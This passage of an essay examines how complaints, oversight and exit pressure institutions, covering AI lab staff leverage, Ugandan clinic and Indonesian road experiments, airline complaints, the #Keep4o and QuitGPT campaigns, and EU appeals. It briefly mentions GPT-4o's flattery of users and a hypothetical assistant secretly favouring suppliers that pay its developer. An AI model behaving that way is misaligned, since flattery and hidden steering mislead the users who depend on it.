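Employees who think AI work itself is too dangerous would find it harder to repeat the threat to quit that OpenAI's staff made in 2023. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff wanted the same thing then, and Microsoft offered them a place to keep doing the same work. Employees who object to the work itself disagree about the remedy, and moving from OpenAI to Anthropic would take them to a company with the same problem. If they left the industry, they would lose their pay and their inside knowledge of what the companies are doing.

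They also may not stay hard to replace for long. The July letter, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Anthropic reported in June that its models were already writing most of the code added to its software.

Automating some of the work doesn't necessarily reduce the staff's leverage. Suppose a laboratory's 1,000 researchers complete 100 experiments a month, and AI raises this to 300. If 700 of them walk out, the remaining 300 people complete 90. That is close to the laboratory's output before AI, but its rivals now complete 300, so a walkout that reduces output by 70% still puts it far behind. The researchers lose their leverage when AI can finish the work without them. If the models could complete 270 of the 300 experiments alone, the same walkout would reduce output by only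 21 experiments, or 7%.

For a while, the few people who can do what the models can't might have more leverage than any researcher has today, because so much other work would depend on them. The organisers at DeepMind don't want to rely on that. They told Steinhorn that the time to form a union is now, before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable too.

Some insiders want AI companies to keep their most advanced models for internal use. Customers can't boycott a model that nobody sells, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Staff would be almost the only people able to object to how a company used the model, and their numbers would fall as it took over their jobs.

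## Field experiments: when complaints and oversight by users work

DeepMind's researchers may be listened to because the laboratory would struggle without them. A mother who takes her child to a government clinic in rural Uganda lacks that leverage. Treatment is officially free, so the clinic loses no fee if she stays away, and she may not be able to afford a private clinic. Economists and political scientists have run experiments to test whether people in her position can improve a service through complaints and oversight.

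In these experiments, researchers randomly choose which clinics, villages or workers get an extra way to complain or keep watch, and compare them with the rest. Because the groups differ only by chance, a later difference between them probably comes from the extra voice. The migration researchers had to look for accidents such as frost to make a roughly similar comparison. But people in the comparison groups could usually complain too, so the experiments measure the effect of adding more voice, not the effect of having any voice at all.

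### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

*Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) studied 50 rural clinics in Uganda. For half of them, local organisations showed residents and staff a report card on their clinic and held two rounds of village meetings about how to improve it. A year later, residents were monitoring these clinics more closely and the staff seemed to be working harder. Use of the clinics was about a fifth higher than in the comparison areas, and about a third fewer children died before the age of five.

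Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, report an attempt to repeat this ten years later, with 187 clinics and 7,288 households in 16 districts. At the start, 45% of households that had needed treatment in the past year had gone to a government clinic and 17% to a private or charitable one. Almost a third had treated themselves or gone to a traditional healer.

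The programme followed the earlier one as closely as possible. A report card compared each clinic with the district average, and local artists drew pictures for people who could not read. About 100 residents met to discuss the report card, and the staff met separately. The two groups then met and agreed on a list of what each would do. Organisers came back every six months to check progress.

After 20 months, residents in these areas were not watching or pressing the staff any more than residents elsewhere. They did not use the clinics more, and their children were no healthier and no less likely to die. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small improvements in these outcomes, except for the pressure that staff felt, where the estimate was less precise.

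The quality of care did rise slightly, by 0.07 standard deviations, which would move a typical patient's experience from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Patients' satisfaction rose by about as much. Clinics were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs in the previous three months, and patients were a little more likely to have privacy and to get a clear explanation of their diagnosis.

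Staff could make all these changes without help from the government. For example, they could order drugs on time or stop selling them privately. Most households (88%) thought these private sales were an important reason for poor services. Raffler and colleagues conclude that staff responded to the programme itself, perhaps because they felt watched, and not to pressure from residents.

### Why the later trial found less

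Child mortality in Uganda fell by about half between the two trials, from 117 deaths before the age of five per 1,000 children born in 2004 to 59 in 2014. Raffler and colleagues compare the two Ugandan trials with four similar ones in other countries and find that the programmes tended to have larger effects where children's health was worse.

| Country and year the programme began | Deaths before age five per 1,000 births | Did residents press the clinic more? | Did more people use it? |
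|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No |
| Uganda, 2014 (Raffler and colleagues) | 59 | No | No |
| India (Uttar Pradesh), 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes |
| Uganda, 2004 (Björkman and Svensson) | 117 | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes |

Child deaths fell in both of the countries where they had been above 100 per 1,000. In Sierra Leone they fell even though residents put no more pressure on the clinics. The meetings may therefore have saved lives mainly by persuading parents to take sick children to a clinic, which has less effect where most parents already do. Raffler and colleagues also found, within their own trial, that the programme increased clinic use and reduced deaths in the areas that started with the most child deaths. They treat this as suggestive because it comes from only part of their sample.

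This explains the deaths better than it explains the pressure, which increased only in the 2004 trial. Poor attendance doesn't convincingly explain the difference. Fewer than 20% of households in the later trial had heard of the meetings, but the earlier meetings drew only about 150 people from areas with around 2,500 households. Fear of the government doesn't explain it well either, because the later trial did no better where the ruling party was weak. The earlier trial covered only 50 clinics, so luck could have exaggerated its result.

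Raffler and colleagues think the usual obstacles, such as the time it takes to complain and doubt that anyone will listen, were too great. Residents also had no way to punish a nurse who ignored them. Those obstacles existed in 2004 as well, so it is unclear why residents overcame them then.

### Information people can use

The Ugandan project eventually covered 75 clinics, according to J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*. At some of them the researchers, now working with the economist Damien de Walque, held meetings without a report card. They reported in 2017 that these meetings improved neither the quality of care nor people's health, while areas that had received report cards were still doing better several years later. The report cards showed residents how their clinic compared with others, which gave them something definite to ask for.

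A report card can still leave people unsure whom to blame. If a clinic has no malaria drugs, the nurse may have sold them, or the government may never have sent them. The nurse will say the government didn't send them, which is easy to believe where supplies are unreliable. In the later trial, people who had been through the programme were slightly less confident that the community would find out if a health worker made no effort, perhaps because the meetings had shown them how little they could see.

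People also watch some things more closely than others. For *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken tried to get Indonesian villagers more involved in overseeing the money for new roads. This reduced theft by officials from the wage budget but not from the materials budget, which was about three quarters of the total. Olken's explanation is that a worker cheated of two days' pay loses his own money, whereas missing sand costs everyone in the village a little. Missing sand is also hard to notice, and Olken's engineers had to dig ten holes in each road to measure it.

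Voters may not act even on clear information about politicians. The Metaketa programme coordinates trials in which separate teams test the same idea in several countries and agree in advance how to combine their results. For its first round, teams planned seven trials in six countries, giving voters neutral information about their politicians' performance before an election. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning and colleagues, 2019) found no evidence overall that this changed whether or how people voted.

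A later Metaketa round had more success with natural resources that communities share, such as forests and water. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough and colleagues, 2021) combined trials from six countries. The trials introduced regular monitoring in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others. Monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and made people more satisfied with how their community managed it. These communities were partly watching their own members, so they could sometimes solve a problem by talking to a neighbour, whereas the patients in Uganda needed a clinic or a ministry to act.

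### Officials who fear a penalty

Olken's main experiment compared villagers' oversight with government audits. It covered 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a road, at an average cost of about $8,900. Auditors normally inspected about 4% of such projects. In 283 of the villages, officials learned before building began that auditors would definitely inspect the project and read out their findings at a village meeting.

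Separately, Olken's team chose villages at random and sent out 300 or 500 invitations in each to the meetings where officials account for the money. People in Java consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head usually decides who gets one. In half of these villages, the invitations came with a form for anonymous comments. After the roads were finished, the engineers estimated what each had cost and compared this with what officials said they had spent.

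About 28% of the reported spending on the road was missing in villages that expected no special audit, compared with about 19% in villages that expected one. Estimates of the effect vary somewhat with the method, and one is only five percentage points, but Olken's preferred estimate is about eight, or roughly $700 on an average project. The invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40%, and villagers returned hundreds of comments per village, but neither the invitations nor the comments measurably reduced the missing money overall.

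The threat of an audit seems to have been enough, since villages audited only after the road was finished did as well as those also audited during the work. The auditors rarely caught anyone stealing. They found fault with 90% of the villages, but mostly over paperwork such as missing receipts, and village officials seldom faced prosecution. This may be why almost a fifth of the money still went missing. Some officials also benefited through their relatives, who got more of the project jobs when an audit was due.

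A village head did have to fear public embarrassment and the next election. Olken estimated that audits cut the missing share to about 6% where the head faced re-election within two years. An audit was more dangerous to a head facing re-election because voters could judge him by its findings.

Timing is one likely reason voters in the first Metaketa round made so little use of what they learned. They heard about their politicians shortly before an election, when it was too late for the politicians to do better. The Indonesian village heads, by contrast, knew before they spent any money that the results would become public. Raffler and colleagues cite a Ugandan experiment by Grossman and Michelitch (2018) that also fits this explanation. Politicians there did better when they knew voters would see reports on their work, but only in competitive constituencies, where voters could plausibly remove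 them.

Audits may also discourage people from keeping watch themselves. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's experiment, separating villages that were promised an audit from those that were not. Involving villagers substantially reduced the missing money in villages without an audit but made no difference in villages with one, perhaps because villagers there left the job to the auditors. If this is right, Olken's average hides a real effect of participation, and villagers could do some of an auditor's work when no auditor is coming. However, the reanalysis came more than ten years after the original results, and dividing an experiment into parts afterwards makes it easier to find a pattern that is due to chance.

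In Uganda, too, staff seem to have responded more to their superiors than to their patients. Where government health officials attended the meetings, care improved nearly twice as much, even though residents there put no more pressure on the clinic. Unlike the residents, the officials could discipline staff. But they chose which meetings to attend, so they may have gone to areas where clinics were already improving.

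### Threatening officials whom voters cannot remove

Citizens may be able to hold an official to account by appealing to a superior who can punish that official. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested this in China, where voters cannot remove the officials who run a county. They posted a request on the web forums of 2,103 county governments from an invented man who, like his wife, had lost his job, and who had a sick mother and a son at school. He asked for help in getting *Dibao*, a basic welfare payment that his neighbourhood committee had refused him.

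Some counties received only this request. For others, the researchers added a sentence or two, chosen at random. In one version the man wrote that people around him had the same problem, and that if the county couldn't help they would "figure out what we can do together". In another he said he would have to report the problem to higher officials. In a third he said he was a long-standing, loyal member of the Communist Party.

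| What the request included | Counties that replied | Counties whose reply anyone could read |
|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 32% | 21% |
| A hint of collective action | 42% | 32% |
| A threat to tell higher officials | 40% | 26% |
| A claim of loyalty to the Party | 36% | 25% |

Both threats clearly increased the number of replies. The claim of loyalty may have made no difference, since an effect of that size could easily be due to chance. Some people who read the requests beforehand had thought the hint of collective action was too mild to have any effect.

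Higher officials help the man in China in roughly the way that a tribunal with the power to fine the hospital helped the nurse with no other job offer. They cannot watch every county, so they rely on complaints to learn which local officials are failing, and local officials know that this could harm their careers. Chen and colleagues also suggest that local officials might fear unrest apart from the risk to their careers, because it makes their work harder and could drive away businesses from which they take a cut.

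Counties were more likely to reply publicly when the man hinted at collective action, presumably to reassure everyone else with the same problem. When he threatened to tell higher officials, counties had more reason to deal with him privately so that the bad news would not spread.

This kind of voice depends on what the superiors want. A county official may worry about a complaint that he ignored a poor family, because his superiors want the welfare system to keep people quiet. A complaint about the superiors' own policy would worry him much less and could endanger the person who made it.

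Chen and colleagues could measure only replies, not payments, because the man was fictitious. Even with the more effective threat, 58% of the counties did not reply. Some replies gave detailed instructions on how to apply, but others were useless, such as a complaint that he had left out his address. Both threats produced more detailed replies, but the threat to tell higher officials also produced more useless ones. Officials who only need to show their superiors that they replied can do so without helping anyone.

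### Who can act, and what complaining costs

A complaint also has to reach someone who can fix the problem. Another Metaketa round tested community policing in six countries, with more foot patrols, more meetings and new ways for residents to report problems. Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Community policing does not build citizen trust in police or reduce crime in the Global South*, found that residents saw more of the police, but crime did not fall and trust in the police did not rise. They found little sign that officers acted on what residents told them. Commanders often moved to new posts, and their stations lacked the money and staff to respond.

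The Ugandan clinics had the same difficulty. Staff could give patients privacy but could not hire another nurse or raise their own low and irregular pay. If residents had pressed harder, staff might have made more effort, but patients might still have waited over an hour and a half to be seen, as they did on average before the programme began.

Complaining has to be safe and easy as well. The anonymous comment forms in Indonesia were meant to protect villagers from retaliation but reduced the missing money only where schools handed out all of them. Elsewhere, the heads of hamlets and neighbourhoods distributed some of the forms, and Olken suspects that the village elite steered them towards its own supporters. An anonymous complaint system may therefore still fail when the people it is supposed to check decide who can use it.

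The experiment in China shows how officials respond to such threats, but not how many people would dare to make them. The applicant was invented, so he risked nothing. A real applicant for Dibao would have to consider what the county might do to him, and his family would need its goodwill for years.

### Being heard without getting a remedy

So far, success has meant that the institution did something differently, but complaining can also change what the person who complains does next. In *Expectations, Wage Hikes, and Worker Voice*, Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham (2022) tested Hirschman's idea that people who can complain are less likely to leave. They worked with garment factories in India just after a pay rise that was smaller than many workers had hoped for. They gave a randomly chosen group of workers an anonymous survey about their working conditions, supervisors and job satisfaction.

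The workers who took the survey were less likely to quit than those who did not, and they missed fewer days of work. The effect was strongest among the workers most disappointed by the pay rise, whom Hirschman would have expected to leave first.

The survey did not increase anyone's pay. It was also anonymous, so managers could not have used the answers to settle individual complaints. Any improvements they made across a factory because of the answers would also have benefited workers who never saw the survey, and so would not have produced a difference between the two groups. The workers who stayed had a chance to say what was wrong, and perhaps hoped it would lead to changes, but they had not received a remedy that the others lacked.

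That is good for the employer, and it may be good for a worker who would have regretted quitting in anger. But it can also reduce the pressure on an employer to fix anything. Suppose ten nurses will quit this year over a hospital's rota, each costs $10,000 to replace, and a better rota that would keep all ten costs $90,000. The hospital saves $10,000 by changing the rota. If two of the ten decide to stay anyway because they were surveyed about the rota, replacing the other eight costs only $80,000. The hospital then keeps the old rota, and all ten nurses are worse off than if nobody had surveyed them.

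Managers do learn from the survey that the rota is the problem, but that helps the nurses only if managers have a reason to act on it. So when a company reports that fewer customers or workers leave after it introduces a new complaints system, we can't tell from that alone whether it is treating them any better.

### From clinics and villages to AI companies

None of these experiments involved an AI service or a company with customers around the world. The officials were mostly local people who would go on meeting the villagers or patients they had let down. An Indonesian official caught stealing might have to return the money in front of his neighbours. Almost nobody who uses an AI assistant will meet the people who trained it, so that kind of shame will rarely restrain its developers. But an AI company can change a product for millions of people within days, whereas a rural nurse may wait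 months for drugs. The company could therefore respond to complaints much more easily, if it had a reason to.

Users of AI can see some problems as easily as the Indonesian workers could see that their wages were short. The shopkeeper will notice if her AI assistant orders 500 candles instead of 50. But if it secretly favours suppliers that pay its developer, the problem is more like the missing sand, and she probably won't see it. Someone would have to examine many customers' orders, much as the engineers dug holes in the roads, before anyone could make a definite complaint.

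The Chinese and Indonesian results suggest that it also matters whether anyone above an institution can punish it. A county government's superiors control its officials' careers, but a global company has no single superior, and a regulator in a small country may have little to threaten it with. Suppose a company earns $50 million a year in such a country, and the change its users want would cost $200 million because the company would have to make it everywhere. Even if the regulator threatened to ban the service, the company would do better to leave the country. The threat could work if the market were larger, if several small countries acted together, or if the company could make the change cheaply for one country.

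AI might also make complaining much easier, which would remove one of the obstacles in Uganda. An assistant could find the right office, write the complaint in the official language and follow it up every week. But Chen and colleagues' experiment depended on officials believing that a message from an invented man came from a real one. One person with a language model could now send every county a hundred different messages, each from a different invented person. Officials and companies might then begin to ignore complaints, or demand proof of identity before reading them. Only about a tenth of the Chinese forums required an identity number. If most places that take complaints began to require one, complaining would be less safe for the people most at risk of retaliation.

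## Observed cases: voice where leaving is hard

The experiments in clinics and villages gave people extra ways to complain. Customers of airlines, chatbot companies and social networks already have several, and their disputes show what complaints can achieve outside an experiment. These disputes are harder to interpret, because the people who complained were not chosen at random and a company that concedes usually has more than one reason.

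### Complaints to airlines

A passenger whose flight lands four hours late has already paid for her ticket, so the airline gains nothing from this trip by compensating her. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2021), in *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty*, explain why it might do so anyway. In their model, each time she travels, she chooses an airline and pays, and sometimes the trip goes badly. If it does, she can complain, which takes time and effort, and the airline can compensate her or refuse. She then decides whether to use that airline again.

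If this happened only once, the airline would offer nothing, so she would not bother to complain. A frequent passenger can do better through an unwritten bargain. She complains whenever a trip goes badly, the airline compensates her, and if it ever refused, she would leave for good. The bargain depends on her threat to leave, though she never has to leave as long as both sides keep to it.

The bargain holds only if her future trips are worth more to the airline than the compensation, and the compensation is worth more to her than the trouble of complaining. Let m be the airline's profit on each of her trips before any compensation, s the chance that a trip goes badly, and δ the value the airline puts today on a dollar of profit from her next trip. The most it would pay to keep her is

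δ × m / (1 − δ × (1 − s)).

Suppose that one trip in ten goes badly and that the airline values a dollar from a passenger's next trip at 90 cents. If it earns $40 a trip, it would pay up to about $189 to keep her. Complaining takes time and annoyance that she values at $30, so any payment between those amounts would leave both better off. If fierce competition cut the profit to $5 a trip, the airline would pay at most about $24, which is less than $30, so complaining would never be worthwhile for her.

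The model therefore predicts more complaints where an airline faces less competition. A dominant airline can charge more, so it loses more when a customer leaves. In terms of the nurse and hospital game, the airline depends more on each customer.

But the model assumes at least two airlines, and a customer who can switch between them at almost no cost. If there were only one airline, a passenger who stormed off would soon come "crawling back", as Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) put it in an earlier version of the paper, and the airline, knowing this, might ignore her. The model explains how complaints can work when people are able to leave but rarely do, so it doesn't show that complaints work when people can't leave.

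To test the prediction, the researchers collected about four million tweets to or about the seven largest US airlines, posted between August 2012 and July 2014, after discarding millions of unrelated ones. They linked tweets to cities by where people lived or were when they posted, then matched the tweets to government records of how many of each airline's flights from that city were cancelled or left more than 15 minutes late each day.

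The study compared good and bad days for the same airline in the same city. Comparing cities could have been misleading, because an airline with few competitors may run a worse service and attract more complaints for that reason. Tweets rose on bad days, and rose more where the airline operated a large share of the flights.

Airlines publicly answered more than 20% of the tweets. They were more likely to answer people from cities where they were dominant and people who mentioned their frequent-flyer programme. People who got an answer were more likely to tweet at the airline again. This fits the idea that companies listen to the customers they most want to keep. It is weaker evidence that complaints led to remedies, because a public answer may be only an apology, and the researchers could not see what airlines offered in private. Some passengers in cities with a dominant airline may also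 have complained because they had few other flights to choose from.

Beard, Macher and Mayo found a similar pattern in 2015 in complaints about American telephone companies. Gans and colleagues report that in this study there were fewer complaints in more competitive local markets, even after allowing for how customers rated the service. Customers who could switch to another company may have done so instead of complaining. The complaints went to the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the industry, so a customer's complaint could have some effect even if her telephone company cared little about keeping her. Neither study counts how many complaints succeeded.

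### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o, the previous default, from most users. Thousands protested, many of them on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with that hashtag from the first nine days. Two researchers read all the posts and agreed on a set of categories. About 13% of the posts described relying on GPT-4o for practical purposes such as creative work, and about 27% described a personal attachment to it. One user had named the assistant Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

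Lai argues that these users turned to voice because they had no real exit. GPT-4o was not an open-weight model, so no rival could supply it, and users who left OpenAI could not take Rui with them. Switching between AI platforms is otherwise easy. In a survey of 237 users, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that only 17.6% used a single platform.

Being denied a choice also seems to have changed what people asked for. Users' rights or consent came up in 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 15% of the others. They came up in about half of the posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", although there were only 31 such posts.

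Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026. Only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Almost half made a specific demand. The most common demands were for OpenAI to explain and answer for its decisions (46% of the posts with demands) and to restore or keep the model (42%). Wu used a language model to sort the posts and has so far compared only some of its classifications with a human reader's.

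Neither study can show how many ChatGPT users felt trapped, because both sampled only people who had already chosen voice. Someone who moved to Claude on the first day had little reason to keep posting under #Keep4o. Both samples were also small, with posts from 381 accounts in Lai's and 6,270 in Wu's.

Even so, the first campaign won several concessions. OpenAI (2026) later said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers wanted more time to adapt their work and preferred the model's warmth. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that in October 2025 Altman promised a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like GPT-4o. OpenAI says the feedback shaped two later models, and it added settings for a friendlier tone. As with the airlines, paying customers got the most, since free users did not get GPT-4o back.

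OpenAI kept control of the model, however. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model, regardless of which model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so two weeks later.

OpenAI's reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that percentage counts free users who could not select the model, it understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who had the choice. For example, if one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users, which is still a small group for a company to lose.

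The second campaign was louder than the first, but it failed. Posts peaked around the model's retirement, and more than 21,000 people signed a petition (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*). In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking a public promise to give plenty of notice. The users who relied on that promise had no way to enforce it, so it was easy to break.

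OpenAI also had a reason to get rid of the model. Critics had called GPT-4o dangerously flattering, and several wrongful-death lawsuits named it. The families who sued were also using voice, and unlike the hashtag campaigners, they could win damages from OpenAI in court. A company facing opposing demands is likely to pay more attention to the people who can cost it more money. In this case, that may well have been better for users' safety, even if the campaigners disagreed.

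Some complaints about the same model had succeeded much faster. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter people so much that many found it unusable, and OpenAI reversed the change after a week. The reversal was easy for OpenAI, since it already had the earlier version and did not want to sell a worse product.

The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that developers could still pay OpenAI to use GPT-4o in their own programs after February, although the company planned to switch off the oldest version in October. OpenAI will shut down the remaining versions on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

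Some campaigners have therefore changed their demand and are using voice to ask for a means of exit. A proposal that one of them posted on 7 October asks OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, but not its training data or methods. If OpenAI agreed, the model's admirers could keep using it without the company's permission.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

People who objected to how OpenAI used its money and its models could respond much more easily, by switching to a rival. The QuitGPT campaign began after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a group supporting Donald Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that the campaign's organisers claimed 17,000 pledges to cancel.

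On 27 February 2026, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. Users posted instructions for deleting ChatGPT accounts and moving to Claude. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates of the user response by Sensor Tower, a market-data firm. The boycott campaign published a number that sounds much larger, which FOX 4 reported in *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*.

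| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Up 295% | US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app on 28 February, compared with the day before | Lee |
| Up 200% | Average daily US uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March, compared with the previous 30 days | Lee |
| Down 13%, then 5% | Daily US users of the app on 28 February and 1 March, each compared with the day before | Lee |
| Down 2% | Daily US users of the app, compared with the previous week | Lee |
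| 2.5 million | People who had cancelled, pledged to stop or shared news of the boycott, as claimed by QuitGPT | FOX 4 |

A 295% rise means that nearly four times as many Americans removed the app on the Saturday as on the Friday, but Lee does not say how many that was. Someone who deletes the app may also keep her subscription or go on using ChatGPT in a browser. The numbers of daily users are more informative, and they hardly changed. Part of the weekend's fall may have been the usual weekend lull, since the total was close to the previous week's.

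The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* explains that the campaign's figure combined website pledges, social media shares and data on app use, so it could include people who reposted the news but kept using ChatGPT. Even 2.5 million departures would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users.

If all 2.5 million had been paying $20 a month and stopped for good, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year. That would have been 2.4% of its revenue, which was then running at $25 billion a year, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. The real loss must have been far smaller, because most users pay nothing.

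A boycott could have made this one deal unprofitable, though, without threatening the whole company. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, puts the Pentagon contract at up to $200 million. OpenAI would have lost about the same amount if 830,000 people had each cancelled a $20 monthly subscription for a year. Nothing in the published data suggests that so many did, but ordinary subscribers could in principle outweigh a customer as large as the Pentagon.

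The boycott also helped a competitor. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. ChatGPT's audience on phones was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

### What changed in the contract

Three days after the deal, OpenAI announced new terms. Its original contract had allowed "all lawful purposes" and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics noticed that this wording might still let the Pentagon buy people's locations and browsing histories from data brokers and have AI analyse them. The new wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal information the government has bought. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security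 Agency would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

This is a real but limited change on paper. The amendment added nothing about autonomous weapons and left "all lawful purposes" in place. Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether surveillance was "intentional" or "deliberate". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language. The amendment also protects only Americans, so it does nothing for users elsewhere, even those who joined the boycott. They must make up more than half of ChatGPT's users, since the United States has far fewer than 450 million people.

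The Decoder attributes the amendment to both users' cancellations and public criticism from OpenAI's own employees. Altman first explained it in a message to staff, admitting the company had rushed the announcement and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the original wording had "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had claimed in a leaked memo that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms because it "cared about placating employees". He was an angry competitor and later apologised for the memo's tone, but he was probably right that OpenAI worried about its staff, who had brought Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave.

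The Pentagon also had to agree. It had just lost one supplier and was telling the public that it had no intention of spying on Americans, so it gave up little by accepting a clause to that effect. It is unclear how much the departures contributed, because users, employees, critics and the Pentagon's own interests were all pushing in the same direction. Still, leaving took little effort and visibly showed that the criticism had spread beyond specialists.

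About three dozen people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters the day after the amendment. Platformer's reporter found that some had come about surveillance and others about water use, billionaires or human extinction. The reporter doubted that they formed a coalition. Several had never used ChatGPT much and were already loyal to Claude, so they had no business to take away from OpenAI.

The campaign was still going in June, when *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described it as youth-led and gaining attention as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. By then its complaint had broadened to the company's power and ambitions. The campaign had not greatly changed the market. In the card records that Egan and colleagues studied, OpenAI had almost five times as many paying American customers as Anthropic in April. Nor had the campaign deterred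 other companies from military work, since Google agreed to a similar deal that month.

The two campaigns don't fit easily with the view that voice always needs exit behind it. People who could easily leave OpenAI won a partial change to a contract within three days. Those who felt they couldn't leave won back a whole model, GPT-4o, in about the same time, but only for six months. However, OpenAI had reason to fear in August 2025 that disappointed subscribers would cancel, even though they said they had nowhere to go, whereas by February 2026 it knew how few people still used the model.

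### Facebook's votes

Both campaigns had to persuade a company that was free to ignore them. For a few years, Facebook offered its users a stronger form of voice. In February 2009, a change to its terms seemed to give the company permanent rights over people's photos and posts. Users protested, and Mark Zuckerberg withdrew the change and promised them a say in future changes.

Under the new system, a proposed change to the rules would go to a vote if more than 7,000 users commented on it. The result would bind Facebook if at least 30% of active users voted, and would otherwise be advisory. Facebook held three votes.

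| Vote | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 666,000 | 60 million | About three quarters favoured the new rules, and Facebook adopted them |
| June 2012 | About 343,000 | 270 million | 87% opposed the new rules, and Facebook adopted them |
| December 2012 | About 669,000 | 300 million | 88% opposed a package that included an end to voting, and Facebook adopted it |

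Turnout was about a third of one percent in 2009 and less than a tenth of one percent in both later votes. The threshold grew with the number of users, from 60 million votes to 300 million, which is more than twice the number of people who voted in the 2012 US presidential election. Facebook was asking users to read two documents about data policy and vote on them.

Facebook said the system had come to reward the quantity of comments over their quality. It had a point, since campaigners had encouraged people to post the same comment thousands of times to force a vote. The company also had a billion users by then, and the few who voted may have had little in common with the rest.

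But the low turnout doesn't show that the users who didn't vote were content. Unlike the shareholders in the voting model, a Facebook user in December 2012 could see that the vote would almost certainly not bind the company, so she had little reason to take part. Everyone who didn't vote, including people who had never heard of the vote, in effect left the decision to Facebook.

Facebook could have avoided this with other rules. For example, it could have chosen 5,000 users at random, given them time to hear the arguments, and promised to accept their decision. A random sample of that size would have represented a billion people far better than 669,000 volunteers did, and its decision would not have depended on mass turnout. But unless a law or a contract prevented it, Facebook could still have abolished the panel when it became inconvenient, as it abolished the votes.

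### Appeals under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users rights that a platform can't abolish. When a social network removes a post or suspends an account, it must explain why and give the user at least six months to appeal for free. It can't leave the appeal decision to software alone. A user who loses can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, usually for free or a small fee, and normally doesn't have to pay the platform's costs if she loses again.

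By the European Commission's count, users challenged about 165 million decisions at the first stage in roughly the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or some 50 million. Many of these users would have found it hard to leave. A musician who loses her account, for example, also loses her followers, and she can't get them back by joining a rival network.

Far fewer people go on to an outside body. According to the Commission, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. This suggests that many users who gave up after the first stage would have won at the second, although the rate can't be applied to all platform decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

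Appeals Centre Europe, a body based in Dublin, had made more than 1,500 decisions by August 2025, and over three quarters went against the platform. But those rulings included default decisions, which the centre makes in the user's favour when a platform fails to send it the disputed post. A user who wins by default may have won without anyone reviewing what she wrote, and she still needs the platform that did not cooperate to put her post back.

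The platform can refuse to carry out an outside body's decision, because these decisions are not binding. It does have to take part in the process in good faith, and the Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide revenue for breaking the Act. The Act also requires each platform to publish the share of these decisions that it carries out, which makes refusal more embarrassing, but the platform does the counting itself. If the platform ignores a decision, the user may have to go to court.

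Suppose that a platform restores the post in 80% of the cases it loses. With a reversal rate of 52%, a user who takes a dispute to an outside body has about a 42% chance of getting her post back. If the platform complies only half the time, her chance falls to 26%. The reversal rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how well the system protects people, because compliance can matter just as much.

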